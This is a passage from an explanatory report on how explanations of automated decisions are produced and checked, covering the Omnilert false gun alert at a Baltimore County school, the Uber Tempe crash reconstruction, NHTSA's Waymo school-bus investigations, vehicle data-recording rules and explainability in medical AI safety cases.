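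Students sued the school district, the police department and the company in November 2026 (CBS News, *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, 2026). In *Omnilert*, the Lawyers' Committee, a civil-rights group that represents four of the students, alleges that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, and that the officer forwarded it to the police. If this is correct, the police received a static image that could not update to show the cancellation.

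There are also two explanations of why the system raised the alert. Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way the student was holding it. According to the inspector general's report, the alert was due to the position and angle of the student's hand, and the system did not take the bag for a threat. A warning about shiny packaging won't help prevent another false alarm if the hand triggered this one. Engineers could test both explanations by running the detector on the image with the bag erased, then with the bag restored and the hand changed.

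### What an alert should contain

An alert needs to show the image, location, reason, confidence and review status. At Kenwood, recipients got an image and a location. These were enough for the trained reviewers, but the principal needed the review status and didn't see it.

An explained version of the alert might look like this, with invented details:

> **CANCELLED at 7:06 p.m. No weapon found. Do not call the police about this alert.**
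> Front entrance, camera 14, 7:04 p.m.
> Reason for alert: object in one person's right hand resembled a handgun.
> Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts have needed the police.
> Reviewed by: school safety office (two people), police safety facilitator.

Designers should build the status into the picture area, not set it beside the picture, so that it stays visible at any zoom level. A screenshot from 7:04 would still show an uncancelled alert, so the original should carry the words "Unconfirmed. Check status before acting." The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.

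**Confidence** is easy to display in a misleading way. A detector might give the crisp bag a score of 90%, meaning only that the image strongly matched the detector's model of a gun, but a principal would probably take it as a 90% chance of a gunman. The record of past alerts is a much better guide to the risk. The county's schools have had thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required staff to notify the police. Even those did not necessarily involve a gun.

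The **reason** should show the reviewer where to look, as a box around the hand would. Some researchers would use a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced a network. Omeiza doubts that a heatmap can tell a passenger or driver something clearly enough for them to respond immediately, and notes that such maps can be spurious. The same doubts apply to a school official with a minute to decide.

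An accurate reason can still fail to help if people see the image differently. Omnilert's reviewers saw a gun, and its spokesperson maintained that most people still would. A minute or two later, three reviewers for the schools saw no weapon. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that several officers who looked at the picture after the search thought it looked more like a bag, though having just found the bag may have influenced them. To learn whether a box, a reason or a longer video improves these judgements, researchers would have to show reviewers a mix of real and false alerts with and without each feature, and count both missed guns and false alarms.

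A better display would not have been enough. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general also found that the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved. The officers who drove to the school were acting on a report of a weapon, and a corrected message on a principal's phone could not reach them. The Lawyers' Committee proposes that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers are told when a call began with an AI alert. It also wants the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation.

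Sending alerts to fewer people is a simpler remedy. Charles County, also in Maryland, installed Omnilert in the same year but sends its alerts only to the security team. The county's director of school safety told The Banner that the district had had no false positives. That is weak evidence for the policy, because Baltimore County serves many more students and limiting who sees an alert cannot stop the software from raising a false one. The policy can keep an unreviewed alert away from people who might act on it, but a principal would learn of a real gun slightly later.

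### Face matching and the two-person check

Face-matching cameras can make the same kind of error by matching someone to the wrong name. The software compares each face in a crowd with a list of wanted people and raises an alert when two faces are similar enough. If an operator accepts a false match, the police may stop someone who merely resembles a suspect.

An explanation here usually shows the two photographs side by side, with a similarity score and perhaps the facial features that contributed most to it. The highlighted features can accurately show why the software matched the faces and still mislead, because two strangers may have very similar eyes. An operator who looks only at those features could miss a difference in the ears.

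Under Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, an organisation using a remote biometric identification system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, typically by comparing them with a database and without their active involvement. According to the Act's introductory text, the system's logs could record the two checks automatically to avoid unnecessary delay. The EU has postponed the start of this requirement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

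The word "separately" matters most here. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a station's cameras scan 50,000 faces a day, including ten people on the list. The software correctly matches nine of the ten and falsely matches 0.1% of everyone else, producing about 50 false alerts. Each reviewer confirms 95% of the correct matches and 10% of the false ones.

| Who confirms the match | Correct matches per day | False matches per day |
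|---|---|---|
| Nobody (software alone) | 9 | 50 |
| One reviewer | 8.6 | 5 |
| Two reviewers, independent | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Two reviewers, the second always agreeing with the first | 8.6 | 5 |

Two independent reviewers cut the false matches to one every two days, but they miss slightly more of the people on the list. A second reviewer who copies the first one's verdict makes no difference. In practice the results will fall somewhere between the last two rows, because both reviewers see the same blurred photograph. An explanation could move the results towards the bottom row if it persuades both reviewers in the same way. The organisation could reduce this risk by having each reviewer compare the faces and record a verdict before seeing the software's score, its highlighted features or the other reviewer's answer.

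The two-person requirement does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception may cover many of the rule's most important uses.

The two-person rule would not have covered Kenwood even if the school had been in Europe, because Omnilert looks for objects and does not identify people. Three people also checked the Kenwood alert, more than the rule requires, and all of them rejected it. A two-person rule could have made a difference only if it had applied to the telephone call at 7:17. The school system's procedure came close to this, because it expected principals to contact the central safety office directly about an incident, and that office knew the alert was false.

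## How do vehicle regulators and investigators obtain and check explanations?

Accident investigators have months to evaluate an explanation, whereas a remote assistant or a school official may have only a minute to decide whether to believe an alert. In the United States, investigators can also legally demand a company's records. But most of what they learn about a machine's internal workings comes from the company that built it, so they need ways to check what the company tells them.

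Two US agencies do most of the work of obtaining and checking explanations for road vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and issues recommendations, which have no legal force. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can demand information from manufacturers and order recalls.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

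The NTSB's reconstruction of the 2018 crash in Tempe shows how much investigators can explain when a vehicle has stored its predictions as well as its movements. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit her. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental ADS and one operator inside. Uber gave the NTSB the system's data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The investigators used these to build a timeline, shortened here:

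| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Herzberg classified as | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stays still | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stays still | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stays still and along the next lane by turns | None |
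| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round the object |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm, and a plan to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

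The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its class. It usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an unknown object no goal, so it treated the object as stationary. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the object's past positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence of Herzberg's movement as she walked across the road.

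At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the system had kept the same classification long enough to use Herzberg's past positions again, but it still predicted that she would travel along the next lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. It never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the system could predict such a crossing from a person's speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

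The braking has a separate explanation. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so in an emergency the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. By the time it ended, the hardest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent the crash. In that case, the software was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gently rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving.

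The speeds in the timeline can be used to estimate how much each decision mattered. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. If the car had started braking immediately within those limits, it would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later raised the limit on the rate of increase to 20, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. But four seconds before impact, when the car was about 76 metres away, steady braking at only 2.6 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time. Withholding braking for one second therefore mattered less than the earlier wrong predictions.

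The NTSB also tested the explanation indirectly, by asking Uber how the changes made after the crash would have affected the outcome. Uber ran a September 2018 version of its software on the recorded sensor data and reported that this version correctly classified Herzberg at about 88 metres and began controlled braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

This result makes it more likely that the crash was a software failure and not a limit of the sensors. It doesn't show which fault was decisive, because the new version kept past positions after a reclassification, no longer held back the brakes and included other changes. Rerunning the original software with only the discarded positions restored would isolate the effect of that fault. Uber also ran the simulation itself, and one of its managers and a director from Volvo sat in the NTSB's vehicle automation group with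 the investigator who led it.

Some of the investigators' evidence came from outside the driving software. Video from inside the car and the operator's phone records showed that the operator was streaming a television show and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB also found that Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked how operators behaved. No explanation by the car could have included any of this. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a status screen would have shown nothing wrong.

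Because of a slight communication delay, even this detailed record does not show whether the gentle slowdown began before the operator took the wheel.

### What NHTSA asked Waymo

NHTSA's investigation of Waymo and school buses began with a news report. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near children getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened an investigation on 17 October. It had one report but considered earlier incidents likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

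A standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. The order doesn't cover incidents without a crash, such as a vehicle passing a bus without hitting anyone, so the agency may learn of these only from journalists, schools or the police, or by asking the company.

On 3 December it asked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) contains twelve numbered requests, several of which cover states, actions and the reasons for them:

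| Subject | What NHTSA wanted |
|---|---|
| Rules | The criteria by which the car or a remote assistant decides whether the car may proceed past a stopped bus |
| States | Whether any system was degraded, and what the car predicted that other road users would do |
| Actions | Video from 30 seconds before each possible violation until 30 seconds after it, alongside the car's speed, acceleration and planned path |
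| Remote assistance | When a driverless car asked for help, and all video of the help it received |
| Causes | The factors behind each incident, and the failure mechanism behind the behaviour in general |
| Explanation | A "brief explanation" of the decision-making that led to each possible violation |
| Tests and changes | Every related simulation and analysis, and every related software change with the reason for it |

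The request calls for an explanation only if the video and the planned paths do not make the car's behaviour fully interpretable. Waymo then has to supply further views of whatever in its perception or planning influenced the decision. This could matter a good deal with a school bus, because a planned path shows that the car was about to move but not why the software no longer kept it stopped.

Waymo had to answer the letter. A company that does not respond promptly and fully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The letter left Waymo to decide how to produce its explanation.

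### Waymo's account of the defect

Waymo's internal safety board had decided on a recall on 2 December, the day before the letter. The company announced its plan on 5 December, as Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports, and filed the papers on 10 December. A recall of a driverless fleet can be a software update that the company has already installed, as this one was.

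Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and gives a causal account with four steps:

1. The software has features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.
2. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do.
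3. After that change, the software sometimes determined that a car yielding to a school bus was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car then moved off to get out of the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

This is a good explanation. It identifies a state (the determination that the car was in the way), an action (moving off) and the reason connecting them. It also answers the contrastive question of why the behaviour appeared in September and not before, given that the features in step 1 were older. The explanation appears under the description of the defect, and the separate field for the cause is empty.

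The dates in the recall report fit the account. Waymo's first known event was on 22 September, and the company counted 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November. It installed the fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus.

The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Waymo supplied the dates and decided which citations were related to this behaviour. According to the report, engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of cars passing buses with the stop arm out, which suggests that cars sometimes did this before the August release too, for some other reason. The November update also contained other changes to behaviour around school buses, so if incidents had then stopped, nobody outside the company could have told which change had stopped them.

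Waymo could test its account much more directly by replaying the recorded encounters on three versions of the software: the one before August, the August release and the fixed one. If the vehicle moved off only with the August release, that would strongly support steps 2 to 4. The recall report mentions "successful validation" of the fix but does not describe that validation. NHTSA's request for all related simulations would cover such a test if Waymo ran one.

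### Incidents after the fix

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after 17 November 2025, which suggests that the account was incomplete or the fix did not work. One drove past a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 after a remote assistant gave a wrong answer, and the NTSB lists another incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, says this is nearly three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. According to Claims Journal, most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, so the agency wants to know whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped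 briefly and then moved while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools had recorded six.

A recall query may lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, or to nothing. It is not a finding that the fix failed or that Waymo broke any rule. Waymo says it has made significant improvements around school buses and has received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes this from the company's comments to Reuters and TechCrunch and notes that it could not check the claim.

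The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. Suppose, with invented figures, that Waymo's cars passed 12 stopped school buses in the eight school weeks before the fix and 13 in the 36 school weeks after it. Most incidents would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about three-quarters, from 1.5 to 0.36. To measure the actual change, an outsider would need to know how many incidents occurred and how many school buses the cars encountered in each period. NHTSA had asked Waymo how often each vehicle encountered a stopped school bus. But Bot Mutiny reports that the filing that opened the query marks the total number of incidents as confidential.

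Waymo's figure of no citations could reflect real improvement, but some violations may also have gone unticketed. A car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and issues a ticket, and Waymo says its first known event did not result in one. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

The later incidents test Waymo's explanation only if somebody looks inside each one. Cars can do the same wrong thing for different reasons, and each reason would point to a different conclusion about the recall:

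| If the data from a later incident showed that… | NHTSA could conclude that… |
|---|---|
| the software again treated the car as impeding the bus, and the car moved | the fix failed or did not cover this situation |
| the car waited until a remote assistant gave a wrong answer | the recall's account may be right, but it did not cover this route to the same violation |
| the software never detected the lights or the stop arm | a perception fault remains that the recall's account does not mention |
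| the software detected them but applied the wrong rule | the rule or the map needs correcting |

The January case in Austin appears to belong in the second row. It is evidence that fixing the fault behind the September failure would not be enough, though it doesn't count against Waymo's explanation of that failure. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) lists the case among several violations after the update, and the query is meant to establish the causes of the rest.

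### Explanations in other Waymo filings

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) to Waymo lists 31 incidents, including Waymo cars hitting gates, chains and parked vehicles or driving on the wrong side of the road. For each incident, the agency asked for the software version, the video, the planned and predicted paths, and a "brief explanation" of the decision-making, as it later did for the school bus incidents.

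A year later, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars because some cars running it had hit chains and gates. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists the cause as "NR", for "not reported". It attributes the collisions to the way the system detected the object or responded to the detection, which rules out very little because it covers both perception and planning. Seven of the collisions were among those in the 2024 request, and Waymo told NHTSA of nine more. The agency may well have a proper explanation of the seven in its files, but a member of the public reading the report learns only that new software made such collisions much less likely.

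Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives a partial explanation. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. The report describes what the car detected and did, but not why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it. The cause field is again empty.

| Recall | What the car did | Reason in the recall report | Remedy |
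|---|---|---|---|
| 25E034, May 2025 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Faulty detection or faulty response | New software |
| 25E084, December 2025 | Moved off past a stopped school bus | The software treated the car as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, after a change in prediction | New software that puts waiting for the bus first |
| 26E026, May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flood water | None | Limits on where and when the cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |

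How important it is to explain a failure depends on the remedy. Waymo can keep its cars off roads that may flood even if it doesn't know why the software drove into the water. To lift that restriction, it will need to know why, and so will anyone judging whether lifting it is safe. Engineers fixing the software need a correct explanation from the start, because if they misunderstand the fault, they may repair the wrong thing.

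The public can see even less of Waymo's answers in investigation PE26001. NHTSA opened it on 28 January 2026, five days after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California. The text of the public copy of Waymo's response includes the regulator's questions but has nothing under the answer headings. A label referring to the Freedom of Information Act suggests that somebody removed the answers before release.

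NHTSA's confidentiality procedure requires a company that claims business secrets to justify the claim and to submit a complete version for the agency and a redacted one for the public. Redactions in Waymo's public answers therefore do not mean that it withheld the information from NHTSA. The agency can check an explanation against the company's data, but researchers, journalists and the injured child's family cannot.

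NHTSA asked how the cars detect children and groups of children, where any remote assistance came from, and how long the connection delay was. The last two were not among its questions about individual school-bus incidents in December.

### Cameras that the company does not own

Outside evidence sometimes changes the account of what happened. In its opening summary, NHTSA (2026) describes the Santa Monica child as running out from behind a double-parked SUV. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) uses footage from a school surveillance camera as well as the Waymo car's own. In this preliminary account, the child got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed in front of that car, behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, and the child had minor injuries.

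Which explanation an investigator should look for depends on how foreseeable the hazard was. A child who appears from behind a badly parked vehicle is hard for any driver to anticipate. But a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time is a fairly clear warning that a door may open, so an investigator would want to know whether the software had predicted that risk.

Austin's school buses also carry cameras that film passing vehicles. Investigators can use that video to check whether the stop arm was out and when the Waymo car moved, without relying on the car's own data. Camera footage cannot show what the software detected or predicted. Investigators need data from inside the vehicle to learn that, and the law requires vehicles to store little of it.

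### Records that the law requires

Ordinary cars often have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. The European Union has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024, but US rules do not require them. If a maker fits one in a light vehicle, Part 563 of the US federal vehicle safety regulations sets out what it must store, such as speed, brake use and seat-belt status. Part 563 does not require data on what an automated system detected, predicted or planned. Under the original rule, the recorder keeps five seconds of speed readings before the crash, at two a second. An amendment adopted in December 2024 extended this to 20 seconds at ten a second and set a compliance date of September 2027 for most makers.

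These recorders are designed for collisions between heavy objects. Part 563 requires a recording when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. If a 2,300 kg car hits an 80 kg person at 63 km/h, roughly the speed in Tempe, the impact slows the car by only about 2 km/h, so the recorder might save nothing. It also would not save anything when a car drives past a school bus, because there is no impact.

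UN Regulation 157 requires a data storage system for automated driving. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and covers cars that keep their own lane on motorways while a driver stays ready to take over. The system stores an entry when the automation switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, has a severe failure or detects a collision. Each entry includes the time, and some include a code for the reason. The code for a takeover request, for example, can show that the driver was unavailable or that the system had failed.

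This record is mainly meant to establish whether the person or the machine was driving. In Tempe it would have shown that the automation was on, which nobody disputed, but not the changing classifications. In Atlanta it might have had no entry for the moment when the car drove round the bus, since the automation stayed on and nothing had failed. The regulation does not apply there anyway, because Waymo's cars have no driver and the United States is not a party to the agreement under which the UN makes these regulations. The ethical black box that researchers proposed for robots has a field for decisions and their reasons, but no vehicle rule described here has adopted it.

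The UN has also drafted rules for automated driving in general, including vehicles with no driver. The responsible working party approved a text in January 2026 and sent it on for a vote that June. The text relies on a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, tests, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use. A new UN regulation takes effect no sooner than six months after governments receive notice of its adoption, so the rules could not yet bind anybody in early December 2026. A parallel text is open to countries such as the United States that have joined a separate agreement, but each would still have to put it into its own law.

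Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies more on powers to demand information than on a fixed list of required data. Authorisation of a self-driving vehicle can require the company responsible for it to collect and share information. The government can then demand more information and call people for interview, and a company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds relevant information. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to understand and reduce risk rather than to assign blame, a role close to that of the NTSB. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of its scheme depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government said it was aiming for full operation in the second half of 2027.

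| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it offers an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| US Part 563 | In force where a maker fits a recorder | A few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force since 2021 for automated lane keeping | Time-stamped changes of control, failures and emergency manoeuvres, some with reason codes |
| Newer UN rules for automated driving | Drafted, not yet binding | A safety case, and reports from the company on vehicles in use |
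| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law, with the full scheme planned for late 2027 | Power to demand information and interviews, and independent inspectors |

The Tempe timeline was possible because Uber had chosen to store classifications and predicted paths for its own development work. In the United States, NHTSA can order a company to hand over such data, but only if the company stored them. The order about Atlanta came ten weeks after the incident, when any data the company had not stored could no longer be recovered.

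### Who writes the explanation

None of these rules requires a vehicle to produce an explanation of why it braked, moved off or carried on. The reason codes in Regulation 157 come closest, since the vehicle generates them at the time, but they give the reasons for changes of control, not for driving decisions. NHTSA does ask for a "brief explanation" of the decision-making, but it asks people at the company to write it.

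An explanation written by engineers can look like a report from the vehicle itself. Waymo wrote that its driving system determined that it was in the way and "then reasoned that it should proceed". Engineers wrote this account after studying a number of incidents. The software may have stored something like a flag for impeding a priority vehicle, or the engineers may have inferred the reason by replaying the encounters. An assessor would want to know which, because a stored flag shows the software's state at the time, while the reliability of an inference depends on how accurately the replay reproduces the encounter.

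A company's account can cover things that no single car could report. The car in Atlanta could not connect its behaviour to a software release in August, because that requires comparing software versions and cars across the fleet. The company can also include test results and its managers' decisions. But its account comes weeks later, and the company may face penalties, lawsuits and bad publicity because of what it says.

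An explanation generated in the car would have had a different use, because it could have revealed the problem sooner. If each car had logged "moving off because this vehicle is blocking a school bus", and the log had been faithful, anyone who read the 22 September entry would have seen that something was wrong. A car should not move off for that reason while the stop arm is out. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and by the company's own count it received 12 related citations before the fix had reached every car.

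Such a message would need the same checks as any other explanation. A car with the Tempe software might have accurately logged its own conclusion, "bicycle travelling along the next lane", even though that conclusion was wrong. Regulators could get much of the benefit without requiring cars to write sentences. They could require each vehicle to store the detected signals, the predictions and the rule that applied every time it decides to move off near a stopped school bus. They could then compare those entries with the company's written account.

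## Do explanations make medical devices safer?

A driverless car acts on its own decisions, but most AI in hospitals only advises. For example, a program may estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but a clinician decides what to do and, as McDermid and colleagues point out, may be legally and morally accountable for the consequences. An automated insulin pump is more like the car, because it changes the dose every few minutes without anyone's approval.

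The safety case for an advisory device usually relies on the clinician to reject bad advice, and an explanation is supposed to make that easier. Researchers can test whether it does by giving clinicians some wrong advice. A device that acts rather than advises usually gives its explanation during or after the action, so its safety has to come mainly from testing and limits on what it can do.

Surgical robots can belong to either group. Many copy a surgeon's hand movements and decide almost nothing. Some joint-replacement robots keep a cutting tool inside a boundary the surgeon planned beforehand, and stop the tool at the edge. If the tracker fixed to the bone slipped by 3 millimetres, such a robot might report that it had stopped at the planned boundary. The report would accurately describe the software's calculation, but the tool's position relative to the bone would be off by 3 millimetres.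 To find the error, the surgeon would have to touch a known point on the bone with a probe.

### A pump that stops insulin at night

In this invented example, a person with type 1 diabetes is asleep while wearing an insulin pump. A sensor under the skin sends a glucose reading to the pump every five minutes, and the pump adjusts its supply of background insulin. Too much insulin can lower a person's glucose until they become confused or lose consciousness.

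| Content | At 02:10 |
|---|---|
| Reading | 5.4 mmol/L |
| Trend | Falling by 0.06 mmol/L a minute |
| Predicted level | 5.4 − (30 × 0.06) = 3.6 mmol/L at 02:40 |
| Rule | Stop background insulin if the level predicted for 30 minutes ahead is below 4.0 |
| Action | Withhold the usual 0.8 units an hour |

The pump could display this explanation:

> Background insulin stopped at 02:10. Your glucose reading is 5.4 and falling, and the pump predicts 3.6 by 02:40. Check with a finger-prick test, especially if you were lying on the sensor. If the result is below 4.0 or you feel unwell, follow your plan for low glucose.

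The finger-prick test is the most useful part of the message, because pressure on a sensor can make it read too low. If the test showed 7.8 mmol/L, the explanation would still be faithful, since the pump did stop because of the reading and the prediction, but the person would be missing insulin they needed. If one unit lowers their glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, an hour without the 0.8 units would eventually leave it about 2 mmol/L higher.

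A glucose sensor that reads too high is more dangerous than one that reads too low. If the sensor read 12 mmol/L when the true level was 5, the pump would deliver extra insulin, which nobody could remove. The message "extra insulin because your glucose is high" would still accurately explain the pump's decision, even though the reading was wrong. A fixed limit on the dose would protect a sleeping person better than any message.

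An insulin pump that acts on a reading every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If it explained each one aloud, users would soon switch it off or ignore it. The designer could instead have the pump store the reasons for every decision and sound an alarm only when the user needs to act. An investigator would also want to know the software version, the meals the user had entered and the amount of insulin still active in the body. Even with all this information, a record of "0.8 units delivered" may show only that the pump's motor turned, not that the insulin reached the user, since the tube could have been blocked.

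### Explanations in the safety case for a ventilator tool

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid, Lawton and Habli examined an advisory device that predicts when a patient in intensive care is ready to come off a mechanical ventilator. If staff remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to reinsert it in an emergency. If they wait too long, the patient has a higher risk of infection and weakened muscles.

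Nobody has a complete specification of which patients are ready, so engineers cannot verify the model against one. Jia and colleagues used explanation methods, including importance scores and counterfactuals, so that people could scrutinise the trained model's behaviour. They then included the results in a partial safety argument.

The York group used importance scores to compare two ventilator networks and found that they gave different weight to age and gender, despite almost equal accuracy. Counterfactuals test a model's output for one patient. Suppose the model classifies a patient breathing 31 times a minute as not ready, but would have classified the same patient as ready at 22. A clinician would find that sensible. If changing only the patient's recorded gender changed the output, the team would have found a fault.

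| Evidence | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High importance for inputs that clinicians use | The model relies on clinically relevant information | Whether it combines that information correctly |
| Low importance for gender or ethnicity | Those inputs have little direct effect | Whether other inputs stand in for them |
| Counterfactuals with sensible changes | The model responds to the patient's condition in the cases tested | How it behaves with other patients |
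| No change of answer after tiny changes in input | Small measurement errors do not reverse the advice | Whether the advice was right to begin with |

Any of these results could be an artefact of the explanation method. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) reviews attempts to break both kinds of method by altering the inputs, the model or the method's settings. It finds that most of the methods are not robust and that using them to understand models in safety-critical applications is risky. A team could repeat each explanation with slightly different inputs and settings, and leave any result that does not recur out of the safety case.

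### A framework for the NHS

Britain's National Health Service requires clinical safety cases for its software. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy the software. Both require a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how the team controls it. The standards don't specify what evidence a team should give about how an AI model reaches its outputs.

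Robert Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, proposed the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework in November 2025 to fill this gap. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* adds explanations to the existing documents at five checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Explanation evidence | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Which inputs dominate the model overall, and signs of bias | Hazard log |
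| Validation and verification | Whether reasons for individual predictions fit clinical expectations | Risk management file |
| Clinical evaluation | Whether clinicians can understand and use the explanations | Clinical evaluation report |
| Risk control | A summary linking the model's reasoning to the safety argument | Clinical safety case |
| Monitoring after release | Whether the model's reasons change over time | Surveillance plan and reports |

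Nobody has yet tested the framework in a live NHS setting. Gigiu illustrates it with a simulated early-warning system for sepsis. An importance analysis shows that the model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to respiratory rate and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The team records the hazard that the model may miss patients with unusual symptoms. It then adds training data, retrains the model and finds that the inputs are better balanced. Clinicians then review examples on a dashboard.

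The hazard entry is a good use of an explanation, because the team can see from it which patients to test. The next step is weaker, because the example gives no figures for missed cases before and after retraining. Only a test on the unusual patients can show that the model now finds them, since a better balance of inputs is not evidence of that.

Gigiu accepts that explanation methods can be unstable and treats their results as "corroborative rather than conclusive". The final checkpoint may be the most useful in practice, because a change in a model's explanations could alert a hospital to a new laboratory machine or a different mix of patients before it has enough outcome data to detect a fall in accuracy.

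The framework cites Articles 61 and 62 of the EU AI Act for monitoring after release, but in the final Act those duties are in Articles 72 and 73. A hospital that used the framework as a legal checklist would need to correct these references.

### The case for relying on validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, object to explanations of predictions about single patients. A heatmap of an X-ray, for example, can show that the model used an area of the lung, but not which features of that area it used. A clinician who sees a sign of pneumonia there will tend to assume that the model used that sign, and so trust the prediction more than the heatmap justifies.

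Ghassemi and colleagues want to rely on thorough validation instead of explanations, including tests on patients from other hospitals. Medicine often works this way. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown they work. Ghassemi and colleagues still think explanations are useful for checking a model as a whole.

Babic and colleagues made a similar objection in *Science* in July 2021. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they argue that explanations added afterwards give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. Science Media Center's *Explainable AI in der Medizin* reports that they advise developers against designing opaque medical AI to explain every result.

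One reply is that validation can miss a model's mistakes. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist quoted in University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describes training data in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model could learn to associate being female with lower risk. If the test data contain the same missed diagnoses, the model will score well for repeating them. An explanation showing that the model lowers its risk estimate for women would give the team a reason to check the diagnoses.

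Another reply is that a slightly less accurate model that clinicians understand might help patients more than a more accurate one that they ignore or misuse. This adds a practical argument to Rudin's case for interpretable models, but it needs evidence from actual use of each device.

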